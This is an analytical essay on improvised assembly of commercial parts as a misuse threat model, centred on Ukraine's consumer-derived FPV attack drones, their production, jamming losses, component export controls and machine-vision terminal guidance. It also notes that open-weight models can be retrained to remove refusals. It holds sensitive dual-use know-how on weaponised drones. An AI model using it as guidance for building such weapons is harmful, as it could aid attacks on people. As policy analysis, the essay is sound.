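# Improvised assembly of commercial AI components as a threat model

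## The claim and its terms

Improvised assembly means joining existing commercial or open-source parts for a harmful use that their makers did not intend, without a dedicated development programme. Examples include a person fixing an explosive charge to a hobby drone and a criminal connecting a freely downloadable language model to ordinary network-scanning software. Researchers in security studies and artificial intelligence (AI) have used the idea, under various names, to explain how small groups gain capabilities that once required an army or a laboratory.

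The claim is that people who combine consumer and open-source parts ad hoc produce dangerous capabilities more often than organised programmes that set out to build them. If this is right, anyone who judges an AI system only by what it can do alone, or only by what a well-funded programme could do with it, will overlook much of the danger.

Assembled capabilities deserve a place in safety testing if they are common enough or harmful enough, even if they do not outnumber programme-built ones. Evidence against the numerical comparison therefore does not remove the reason for testing them, at least for a while.

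### Vocabulary

A threat model is a stated account of who might cause a harm, with what capability, by what path and against whom. AI developers rely on threat models in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe harms and limit them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores these frameworks, quotes one developer's requirement that it be possible to identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm". Who the attacker is tends to get less attention than the path. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed how developers assess misuse before releasing a model and concluded that they routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or inconsistent. Zhang proposes that evaluators write down six things about the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge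 of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon.

A component is a part that the public can obtain and that works on its own. Examples are a flight controller (the small computer that keeps a drone stable), a vision model that recognises objects in images, a language model, or a tool that scans a network for machines. An organised programme is a funded, staffed and sustained effort by a state, company or group to develop a capability. This includes a militia with a workshop, a budget and full-time engineers, whatever its legal status.

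An AI model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Zhang mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Once the model is published, the developer cannot recall it or see what people do with it, and users can retrain it to remove the refusals it was trained to give. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model and a scaffold together form an agent, which can carry out a task over many steps. An agent is therefore already an assembly, often of a model from one maker and tools from several others.

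### Who organises the work, and where the parts come from

The definition of improvised assembly combines two conditions. An ad hoc group organises the work, rather than a programme, and the parts are ordinary commercial and open-source products, rather than things built for the harmful purpose. Either condition can hold without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Commercial or open-source parts | Purpose-built parts |
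|---|---|---|
| **Ad hoc group** | Ukrainian citizens combining off-the-shelf technologies in early 2022 | A small armed band buying AK-47 rifles on the black market |
| **Organised programme** | Ukraine's state-run "Army of Drones" | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |

The claim is about the top left cell, ad hoc groups with commercial parts.

Both Ukrainian entries come from one war. *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation*, by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2023), describes how a fairly small number of technically literate citizens helped resist the Russian invasion of February 2022 by combining simple products that anyone could buy. By mid-2023 the Ukrainian state had greatly expanded its Army of Drones and opened a portal, Brave1, to connect private inventors with the armed forces. Many of the drones were still commercial models, but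 the organisation was no longer ad hoc.

"Improvised assembly" has to meet both conditions, while "organised programme" refers only to who does the organising, so the claim compares one cell of the table with a whole row. This makes it hard to score a programme that buys its parts in shops, such as the Army of Drones. Readers who agree on the facts will disagree about whether it supports the claim, depending on whether they are more impressed by how far consumer drones have come or by the ministry behind the programme. Under the definitions used here, the Army of Drones is an organised programme and counts against the claim.

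The top right cell is easy to forget because a group there has bought the finished product of someone else's programme, without running a programme or assembling anything itself. Factories across the Warsaw Pact states, Egypt and China supplied AK-47s to both legal and illegal arms markets, according to a review of Cronin's book *Power to the People* in the online magazine War on the Rocks.

The term "non-state" also covers groups that are not "ad hoc". Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* reports that many non-state actors prefer cheap and readily available drones, but also that Iran supplies Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis with higher-end unmanned systems. None of the three is a state's regular army, but each has a standing organisation and a state sponsor. An attack with a drone supplied this way is very little evidence of what a few people can do with parts from a shop.

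### Three readings of "more often"

"More often" could refer to the number of incidents, the total harm they do, or the worst single harm, and the comparison can come out differently depending on which is meant. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in one year ad hoc groups carry out 100 attacks that kill two people each, while a programme carries out one attack that kills 1,000. The ad hoc groups carry out more attacks, 100 to 1, but the programme kills more people in total, 1,000 to 200, and in its worst attack, 1,000 to 2. If there are 600 small attacks instead of 100, the ad hoc groups also kill more people in total, 1,200 to 1,000, but the programme still carries out the deadliest attack.

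Total harm is the number of incidents multiplied by their average harm, so a count alone is not enough to determine it. A single rare disaster can largely determine the average. The worst single harm does not depend on the number of small incidents.

Dynamite and the atomic bomb are a real example of this pattern. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, traces the first global wave of modern terrorism to dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 and which people in Oregon could buy for 36 cents a pound. Anarchists and others carried the violence to every continent except Antarctica. They killed or injured thousands of civilians, and the wave included dozens of assassinations of presidents, prime ministers and monarchs. The Manhattan Project led to two wartime bombings, far fewer than the attacks with dynamite. But no single dynamite attack did nearly as much harm as the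 bombing of Hiroshima, and because the two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people, they also did more total harm, at least if one counts only direct victims.

That last condition matters a great deal. Cronin observes that accessible weapons, new means of communication and small-group violence were all in place by the time an assassin shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Small groups will rank very differently on total harm depending on whether the count includes only the people killed that day or also the First World War.

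Incident counts miss capabilities that have not been used. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so counts of later attacks leave out the world's nuclear arsenals, though most people consider them dangerous. Programmes also tend to be secret, whereas a bombing or a drone strike is usually public within hours. A raw count therefore probably makes the claim look stronger than it is.

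*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's expertise, money, materials and access to the rungs of a ladder. AI can add some rungs. The height of the gate measures how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it would be. An easy attack can be terrible if the target is badly chosen or badly defended, so the difficulty of making the worst weapons doesn't guarantee that the worst harms will always be limited to programmes. In the nuclear case, though, difficulty and severity do go together. A model may explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material, and a state that already has them gains more from the explanation than a novice does.

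*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests how improvised assembly might spread. Knowledge of how to fight with drones already passes from one conflict to another, and AI capabilities "could raise the ceiling on potential damages" if they spread by the same routes. This forecast is conditional, so it is weaker evidence than a documented case would be.

Some apparent disagreements about which threats AI companies should focus on disappear once it is clear whether the claim is about the worst single harm or the most frequent attacks. An article in TIME criticises the companies for concentrating on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglecting states and terrorist groups, which seems to be the opposite of the worry that assessors focus too much on programmes. A developer could be right to put a pandemic virus first, as a candidate for the worst single harm, and still know little about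 the most frequent attacks. The article adds that the technical steps towards improvised explosives or chemical weapons differ from those towards a transmissible virus, so tests for one are a poor guide to the others.

### Where the idea comes from

The AI version of the argument took shape in February 2018, when 26 researchers from universities, companies and civil society published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a survey of how people might use AI to do harm. The survey started from three properties of the technology. AI systems are often efficient, meaning that once trained they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person. They are often scalable, meaning that more computing power or more copies let them do the task many more times. They also spread easily, since researchers publish their code and others reproduce new algorithms within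 days or weeks. Efficiency and easy spread together let more people carry out attacks that used to need skilled labour. With scalability added, existing attackers can attack much more often, including targets that were previously not worth the effort.

The main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker studies a victim and writes a message tailored to that person. The research and writing take time, so attackers reserved the method for valuable targets. If they automate both, they no longer need to be so selective.

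"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) came close to describing improvised assembly in its discussion of physical attacks. It noted that cheap hobby drones had recently allowed the Islamic State to attack from the air without AI, and that open-source software for recognising faces, planning routes and coordinating robots was easy to find. It also noted that the method is limited because an attacker needs a payload as well as a drone, and developed countries have long restricted explosive materials with reasonable success.

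Brundage and colleagues argued that AI widens the set of capable attackers. They did not make the stronger claim that improvised assembly outdoes organised programmes, and they expected armies and police forces to keep their advantage in resources and technology. They worried about small groups and individuals because such people may want things almost nobody else wants, which makes them hard to anticipate. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack, and their case was a forecast from properties of the technology. It mainly supports expecting more incidents, provided that enough of the newly capable people also want to attack.

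A few months later, a Munich group of students and young professionals called ConsciousCoders tried to make the assembly part concrete. Their paper is dated August 2018 but appeared online only in March 2024. In *A Technological Perspective on Misuse of Available AI*, Pöhler, Schrader and colleagues (2024) objected that United Nations talks on autonomous weapons dealt mainly with systems developed for military use, and so overlooked what people could make from civilian ones. They defined misuse as any use that the producer did not originally intend. They noted that much of it is benign and drives innovation, but their paper is about malicious misuse.

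They sketched three cases. The first was automated spear phishing on a social network, which they judged an undergraduate in computer science could carry out. The second was propaganda with faked video and voice, which they judged to require the skills of a graduate student. The third was a swarm of armed robots that plans its own tactics, which they thought would require graduate or doctoral training in electrical engineering or computer science. For each case, they drew a diagram of the system and estimated how openly available the data, software and hardware were.

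All of this was on paper. Pöhler and colleagues did not build any of the three systems, so their statement that the cases "can be built" from existing components is a judgement about feasibility. Their own notes on the swarm show how much that judgement leaves open. Software for mapping and for avoiding collisions came ready to use, but the weapons were usually not civilian goods and took more effort to get. The tactical planning was to come from programs that play poker, and adapting those to a battlefield would, they conceded, take "a lot of effort". So the parts were available and the join between them was the unsolved problem. They also set aside the question of what kind of attacker would do the work, which means that the paper speaks to the columns of the table above and hardly at all to the rows. (The skill estimates are those of 2018, too. General-purpose language models have since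 made the phishing case far easier than an undergraduate project.)

Their remedies follow the same division into parts. Platforms would classify components as critical or not, register and certify users who want the critical ones, and give everybody else a reduced version. For data, this could mean encryption or removing sensitive detail from datasets. For hardware, they wanted experts to review which AI technologies are dangerous and to advise international bodies, although they saw that home 3D printing would weaken any export control. For software, code-sharing sites such as GitHub would ask for identification before releasing sensitive code. They admitted that somebody would still have to find out whether certifying users works. Because the threat comes from assembly, classifying components one by one can also approve every part of a dangerous whole.

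In *Power to the People* (2020), and more briefly in an article the same year, Cronin argues from history that technological revolutions affecting military power are either closed or open. In closed ones, such as the nuclear revolution, governments run long, expensive programmes and restrict who may learn about them; Small Wars Journal quotes the book on forces that "restrict access to emerging technologies". In open ones, commerce drives development, and ordinary people can buy the results, tinker with them and find "new surprise combinations of these technologies". The late nineteenth century was open, with Nobel experimenting in a backyard shed, Guglielmo Marconi working on radio in an attic and the Wright brothers building an aeroplane in a home workshop, each for less than $1,000. Most of the twentieth century was closed, and the present open period began in 1993, when the United States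 deliberately released maturing information technologies to commercial development.

The technologies that matter most in Cronin's account are seldom the best ones. Air University Press, in a review of the book, lists the traits Cronin looks for: accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and no longer cutting-edge. Cronin writes that private actors can now perform functions that once required a trained army, less competently than an army but at a level "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact". Later writers have found the same pattern in current wars. Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Washington think tank, argues that civilians with coding skills, 3D printers or consumer drones can make a real difference on the battlefield, and that practices from Ukraine have spread to the rebels fighting Myanmar's junta.

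Open and closed describe who has access to a technology, and they correspond only loosely to ad hoc groups and programmes. The AK-47, one of the two main historical cases in Cronin's book, was a military weapon from the start and became accessible afterwards. Dynamite, the other, was a single commercial product, so a bomber who bought some had combined very little. Cronin also traces the parts of today's open period back to closed or state-funded work: the internet grew out of a Pentagon research network, taxpayers paid for satellite navigation, and the main components of the smartphone came from US government programmes. Someone who assembles a weapon from such parts has no programme of their own but draws on the results of several. The claim that the resulting capability comes from improvised assembly is therefore plausible only if one counts just the last step, in which somebody joins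 parts that anyone can already get.

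## How consumer drones became a weapon in Ukraine

Cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones are a good test of how much that last step contributes, because Ukraine went from hobbyists building them in home workshops to a large arms industry in about three years. An FPV drone is a small drone that a pilot steers using live video from its camera. In war, it often carries an explosive charge and makes a single flight.

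### The parts and why they interchange

Most FPV drones are quadcopters, which have four propellers. The airframe holds the other parts together, and battery-powered electric motors turn the propellers. The flight controller reads motion sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second, so the pilot only has to steer. A camera sends the pilot live video, and a radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone. The payload is whatever the drone carries.

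Before the war, hobbyists were already buying these parts separately for racing and filming, and manufacturers had largely settled on common sizes and connections so that one company's parts would work with another's. The flight controller works the same way whatever the payload, so a user can give the drone a new job without redesigning the rest of it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, describes four versions of a single platform: an attack drone with an explosive charge, a bomber with a release mechanism, a scout with extra sensors, and a signal relay with relay equipment.

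Ukrainian forces use many finished consumer drones, such as the Mavic from the Chinese company DJI, but have no influence over how DJI develops them. Local makers can, however, change FPV drones themselves. As units asked for heavier loads and longer range, these makers moved from small airframes, which were easy to assemble, to larger ones.

These drones are best known for their price. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reported a strike on a helicopter that cost as much as 47,500 of the drones. However, the drones rarely hit helicopters, and the comparison leaves out the drones that missed their targets that day.

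### From volunteers to state contracts

*Game of drones*, an October 2025 study by Nieczypor and Matuszak from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, reports that small drones were used in the fighting in Ukraine in 2014, at first for reconnaissance, and that soldiers were dropping explosives from them by 2015. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, soldiers relied on whatever drones they could buy in shops. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports that civilian hobbyists helped fly them and that volunteers taught troops to stream the video over Google Meet so that others could watch the battlefield live.

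The army gave its drone units little money at this stage. Volunteer networks raised funds from the public instead, and many people began assembling drones privately, often in makeshift home workshops. Ihor Krynychko, a co-founder of the drone maker Skyassist, showed NPR (2024) a prototype reconnaissance drone he described as "literally made in the kitchen". By then the company was producing hundreds of drones a month.

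FPV drones came slightly later than the converted consumer models. *A First Point View*, an analysis in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, puts Ukraine's 2022 FPV production at a few thousand. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) dates their appearance on the battlefield to 2023 and attributes it to a shortage of artillery shells. The two dates are compatible if only a few units had FPV drones in 2022.

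The Ukrainian state got involved early, launching the Army of Drones in July 2022, less than five months after the invasion, and the Brave1 scheme for inventors in 2023. By February 2025 Brave1 had awarded more than 470 grants worth 1.3 billion hryvnias (about $31 million at that year's exchange rate). The army formed its first drone assault companies in early 2023, and in June 2024 Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its military. The purely ad hoc period was therefore short, although volunteers did much of the work for longer than those dates suggest.

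Mass purchasing took longer to begin. The defence ministry bought only "thousands" of drones in 2023, according to its procurement policy director, Glib Kanievskyi (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2025). By the end of 2024, the ministry and the state communications service had together bought over 1.5 million. Nieczypor and Matuszak count government contracts for 1.6 million drones in 2024, equal to nearly three quarters of the roughly 2.2 million Ukraine made that year.

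In December 2025, Ukraine's defence minister expected the armed forces to have received 3 million FPV drones by the end of the year (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). The state procurement agency had supplied 2.4 million, and a state-run online marketplace had delivered another 200,000. At least 2.6 million of the 3 million therefore came through state channels, though the minister's total may leave out drones that volunteers give directly to units.

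### Checking the production figures

*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, gives the most dramatic account of this growth. Molloy writes that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and that more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. Molloy calls this an increase of 900 per cent, but 4.5 million is 900 times 5,000, an increase of 89,900 per cent.

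The 900 per cent figure belongs to a different comparison, of monthly output. Molloy cites a July 2025 news story for it, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone production soars, creating sky army ten times bigger* (2025) gives the figures behind that story, a tenfold (900 per cent) rise from 20,000 drones a month to over 200,000 within a year. (Unmanned Airspace reported the same percentage for an earlier rise, from 5,000 drones a month to 50,000 in half a year.) Even this comparison probably starts too low. At 20,000 a month, Ukraine would have made 240,000 drones in 2024, but CSIS counts more than 1.5 million FPV drones alone, so the 20,000 figure can describe the beginning of that year at most.

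The company numbers are better supported. A government adviser quoted in DW's *Ukraine* also counted seven manufacturers at the time of the invasion, and 150 a year and a half later. Nieczypor and Matuszak found 463 new companies in the aircraft industry's registration records between January 2022 and April 2025. Almost all of the recent growth came from drones, which fits a total of around 500. That total includes makers of every kind of drone, of which the National Security and Defense Council counts just over 160 that make FPV drones.

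In early 2025, Glib Kanevskyi of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence estimated that industry had the capacity to make about 4.5 million FPV drones that year and announced a plan to buy them all. Deliveries came to about 3 million, and the budget probably explains much of the gap. In another statement, Kanevskyi put the 2025 budget for FPV drones at just over 44 billion hryvnias, or about $1.06 billion. At $400 each, that pays for 2.6 million, close to the 2.4 million that the procurement agency supplied.

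Ukraine went from a few thousand FPV drones in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025, very roughly 600 times as many. The figures below mix production, deliveries, capacity and plans, because nobody has published one consistent series.

| Year | FPV drones | Drones of all types |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A few thousand made | About 5,000 made |
| 2023 | No separate figure | 600,000 to 800,000 made |
| 2024 | More than 1.5 million made | 2 to 2.2 million made |
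| 2025 | About 3 million delivered | At least 4 million made |
| 2026 | Capacity above 8 million | 7 million planned |

The higher totals for all types and the plan for 2026 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The capacity figure is from the National Security and Defense Council.

The latest figures for 2026 come from the defence ministry, which announced on 11 October that its procurement agency had already contracted for 54 per cent more FPV drones than in the whole of 2025, and that deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold (Ukrinform, *Із початку року Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше БПЛА*, 2026). *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) covers the same announcement, but its headline wrongly refers to production instead of deliveries, and a 3.7-fold rise is an increase of 270 per cent, not 370.

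The ministry did not say which period of 2025 it used to compare deliveries. It more likely compared the same months of both years, because a comparison with all of 2025 would mean the agency had delivered nearly 9 million FPV drones by early October, more than the annual capacity of a little over 8 million. Deliveries in 2026 would still be far ahead of those in 2025.

### Battlefield effect and losses

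Several estimates put the drones' share of casualties at around three quarters. Nieczypor and Matuszak cite 70 to 80 per cent of Russian killed and wounded, and Molloy gives about 80 per cent. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, estimated 70 to 80 per cent for both sides in January 2026, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). By the usual estimate, short-range drones also account for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. That figure comes from *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a study of the fighting in 2024 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London.

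These estimates agree well, but they are probably not independent, since most outside analysts rely on Ukrainian military sources for at least part of their data. Drones also film their own strikes, so the casualties they cause may be attributed more reliably than those caused by artillery. Drones' share of the casualties an army inflicts will also rise when the army is short of shells, even if the drones do not improve.

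Most individual drones fail. Nieczypor and Matuszak estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes do not destroy their target, while *A First Point View* cites the same RUSI range as the share of drones that never reach it. The difference matters for armoured vehicles, which can survive a hit. CSIS gives a lower success rate for manually piloted drones, 10 to 20 per cent, with eight or nine drones for each target.

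Jamming causes a large share of drone losses. Russia has placed thousands of jammers along the front to drown out the radio link between pilot and drone. Nieczypor and Matuszak cite an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 per cent of all drones on both sides in 2024, but their source dates from June, so the figure can't cover the whole year. Evidence conflicts on whether drones are becoming more successful. Wired reported that success rates for high-quality Ukrainian drones rose from 30 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024, but in 2025 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was falling constantly.

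A weapon that usually misses can still cause most of the casualties if it is cheap and plentiful. According to Nieczypor and Matuszak, a brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month, although it typically gets to use several hundred. At $400 each, 2,500 drones cost $1 million. A success rate of 10 to 20 per cent means 250 to 500 successful strikes at $2,000 to $4,000 each, which is cheap by military standards. A fundraising campaign might cover $1 million a month for one brigade for a while, but it could hardly cover a whole army.

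Both armies keep changing the drones to get around jamming. A Ukrainian participant told Molloy that within one year of FPV use, the circuit boards, software and radio frequencies had all changed. Some developers added software that steers the drone over the last part of its flight. Others replaced the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and can't be jammed. Drones with the cable cost more, carry a smaller payload and are less agile.

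The history of fibre-optic drones shows that improvisers do not always move faster than states. Ukrainians had fibre-optic models in 2023 but dropped the idea in favour of AI guidance. Russia began using its own in the summer of 2024, mass-produced them from early 2025, and used them to help drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine then had to catch up. By September 2026, 231 of the 650 drone systems the government had approved that year used fibre-optic links, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026).

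Drones alone have not been decisive. The Latvian service judged that they make the war more dynamic locally but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough. Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reported that Justin Bronk of RUSI has warned Western armies against relying on drones as heavily as Ukraine does, partly because of the problems Ukrainian forces have had.

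### What the state supplied

The state's largest contribution was money. In the first half of 2026, the procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (around $8 billion at the 2025 exchange rate), twice as much as a year earlier, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Для війська за пів року законтрактовано БПЛА на 333,6 млрд грн* (2026). FPV drones made up the largest group.

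Other governments also fund these drones. Chiu (2026) reported in *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* that Germany financed 50,000 FPV drones from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, with targeting software from a US firm. SkyFall also supplied the $400 drone that destroyed the helicopter, so even the favourite example of cheap improvisation was a factory product.

Ukrainians could eventually assemble far more drones than anyone could pay for. Ukrainian makers of drones and jammers used only 37 per cent of their capacity in 2024 because they lacked government contracts, according to an industry association that *A First Point View* cites. The 7 million drones of all types planned for 2026 are also below the capacity for FPV drones alone.

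Makers also got information from the front through procurement. Units order from the state marketplace, DOT-Chain Defence, and the procurement agency signs the contract and pays. In the first half of 2026, items in stock arrived in nine days on average. A maker whose drones disappoint can lose its next order within weeks. Ukrinform's *Військо від початку року отримало понад мільйон дронів та іншої техніки* (2026) reported that by September the marketplace had delivered over a million drones and other items that year. Since March 2026 the ministry has also used battlefield data to decide which drones to buy directly. Earlier, the state had given brigades 2.5 billion hryvnias a month to spend, but some did not spend it because they had no procurement specialists, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian manufacturers able to produce 4 million drones per year, Umerov says*.

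Volunteers and hobbyists also trained the first drone pilots. The army had no formal specialisation for drone operators at first but has since created several. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes many hours of practice, so the army needs trained pilots as much as it needs drones.

The training data also began with volunteers, who started collecting and labelling footage of Russian equipment in 2022. Their team later became part of the defence ministry's Delta system, which gives commanders a shared map of the battlefield. CSIS reports that the team built a standard military dataset and lets approved companies train their software on parts of it inside a protected system. The footage came from the whole front, and no private workshop could have gathered it.

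Accounts of the drone industry give less attention to explosives, perhaps because an army at war already has them. CSIS describes the charge on some FPV drones as an improvised explosive device, so people improvised the payload too. But they were working for soldiers with lawful access to munitions, whereas Brundage and colleagues expected a lack of access to explosives to hold back attackers in developed countries.

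State involvement also caused problems. In December 2024, new rules required suppliers to certify their drones because the Unmanned Systems Forces were flying over 250 models built to very different standards. Nieczypor and Matuszak report that the rules slowed deliveries and created new opportunities for corruption.

### An improvised weapon or an improvised prototype

People in workshops may have improvised a dangerous weapon that the state later paid to have made in larger numbers, or they may have improvised a prototype that became dangerous only once an organised programme took it up. The difference matters outside Ukraine because small groups can copy a prototype far more easily than they can copy a programme.

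Several facts support calling the capability improvised. Hobbyists and small firms came up with the design while the army was still underfunding its drone units. Private companies also make most of the drones. Just Security puts their share of FPV output at about 90 per cent and calls the arrangement "drone Keynesianism", after the economist John Maynard Keynes, since the state guarantees demand and hundreds of firms compete to meet it. Volunteer groups such as Dignitas still adjust their tools in constant contact with soldiers, and Ukraine approved 650 new drone systems in under nine months, which it could not have done by planning everything centrally.

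But a private company with a factory, engineers and a government contract is an organised programme under the definition used here, so private ownership is weak evidence of improvisation. The timing is better evidence, and it suggests that improvisation produced a prototype rather than the large-scale effect that came later. The estimates that drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties date from 2025 and 2026, after the state had begun buying drones by the million, a quantity it needed because so many missed. The factories that ran at 37 per cent of capacity had the parts and skill to make more drones but needed someone to pay for them.

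Russia had less need than Ukraine for the workshop stage. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy drone hardware within weeks. By 2025 Russia was aiming to make 2 million FPV drones a year, according to a Ukrainian intelligence official quoted by The Kyiv Independent. If the hardware can be copied that quickly, most of the difficulty must be in producing, supplying and flying the drones in quantity.

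The evidence therefore fits an improvised prototype better, at least for the drones' effect since 2024. It is weaker for the first year, because none of the casualty shares above covers 2022. Nobody can say with much confidence how deadly the workshop drones were before the state took over, and Cronin credits citizens with real help in resisting the initial invasion. The two stages also overlapped, since the state programme bought new improvisations from the same people throughout. *U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the US military has ordered 1,320 more drones from one Ukrainian firm, which suggests how conventional a product they have become.

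A small group that copied the prototype would have a much weaker weapon than Ukraine has. With ten drones and the success rates that CSIS gives for manual piloting, it could expect one or two hits. But those rates come from attacks on armoured vehicles and soldiers who expect them, at a front full of jammers. Away from a war zone, a larger share of drones would probably get through, so Ukraine's miss rates could understate the risk to civilians.

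### Controls on drone parts

China supplies much of the drone equipment both armies use, so its export limits are a test of whether restricting the supply of components works. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 drones weighing up to 7 kilograms from China in 2024, 98 per cent of its imports in that class. The Chinese share was 9.5 per cent for drones above 25 kilograms. Ukrainian factories also buy Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and electronics.

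(These imports sit oddly with the common statement that Ukraine made 96 per cent of the drones it used in 2024. The ministry's own version is that 96 per cent of its spending went to Ukrainian manufacturers "and suppliers", and a supplier can sell an imported drone.)

CSIS lists a Chinese ban on selling key drone and microelectronic parts to Ukraine among the pressures that shaped Ukrainian development. In May 2025, President Zelensky said China had stopped delivering drones to Ukraine and the European Union. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) repeats this claim and adds that Ukraine quickly found suppliers in Europe and the United States, but names no source. Nieczypor and Matuszak checked Zelensky's statement against Ukrainian and EU customs data and found no halt in either.

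Most of the Chinese goods reach Ukraine through third countries, above all Poland, whose drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024 and reached €422 million in the first seven months of 2025. A Chinese restriction aimed only at Ukraine would therefore have little effect, and Nieczypor and Matuszak think China is unlikely to impose an embargo on all countries. Russia's supply has also been hard to cut. The Ukrainian official who gave the Russian production target said that firms behind it use shell companies and change their names to evade export controls and sanctions.

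Ukraine has also replaced some Chinese parts with its own. The drone maker Vyriy buys 70 per cent of its components domestically, and in March 2025 it announced a first batch of 1,000 drones with all major components made in Ukraine. The government encourages this by offering long-term contracts to manufacturers whose domestic parts make up more than half of the total value. Molloy describes a Ukrainian substitute for the Mavic, nicknamed the Shmavik. This took engineers, time and guaranteed orders, which a state can organise but an ad hoc group usually can't. However, a group that wants ten drones doesn't need to replace China as a supplier, because it can buy ordinary hobby parts in quantities too small for customs to notice.

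The customs data suggest that nobody has enforced a complete control on drone components in this war, so it does not show that such controls never work. The controls so far seem to have raised costs and encouraged local production without stopping either army. Optical fibre is the most likely weak point, since about 90 per cent of the supply on the Ukrainian market comes from China. When world fibre prices jumped in 2026, the Ukrainian government introduced a way to adjust prices in its existing contracts, and deliveries of fibre-optic drones continued.

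## Adding machine vision to cheap drones

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone to an already chosen target during the last part of its flight. Ukrainian developers added it to FPV drones mainly because jamming is often worst just before impact. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot who has steered a drone for several kilometres can lose control of it a few seconds from the target. Hills and buildings can also cut the radio link.

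With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target appears in the video, selects the target from outside the jammer's range, and hands control to software. The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that makes one of these systems, showed CSIS that it uses one program to track the target from frame to frame and another to fly the drone. Both run on a small onboard computer, so the drone stays on course when the link fails. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that drones cover 100 to 1,000 metres this way.

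The pilot also needs much less practice. Soldiers can learn to use the software in anything from 30 minutes to a day, CSIS reports.

### Tracking, recognising and choosing

The simplest guidance software tracks a patch of pixels. The pilot marks a spot on the screen, and the program looks for the same pattern in each new frame without identifying the object. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. The software tends to fail when the pattern changes, for example when a vehicle drives into shadow or under trees.

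Software that recognises a class of object copes better. Developers train a neural network on labelled images until it can distinguish trucks or tanks from their surroundings, so it can find a truck again after the light changes. It can also point out vehicles that the pilot has missed, at an average distance of about 1 kilometre in combat, according to CSIS. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a human, but that distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remained unsolved.

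Choosing a target means the software decides which object to attack. This can take little extra code, since a program that marks every truck in view needs only a rule for picking one, but it leaves nobody to catch the program's mistakes.

The only machine-vision function clearly in mass use is tracking a target that a person has picked. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation from August, reported that both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had chosen. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and to spring 2026 on the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. Recognition of target classes is sold as an aid to tracking. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module has a separate neural-network mode for armoured vehicles,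 but it is unclear how often pilots use it. Both armies are testing drones that choose their own targets.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

Most of the Ukrainian software started as free, publicly available vision models. Bondar told Breaking Defense that developers retrained these on Ukraine's classified combat footage, which spared them the most expensive part of the work. The CSIS study found that terminal guidance raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20 per cent under manual piloting to around 70–80 per cent, so one or two drones per target were often enough.

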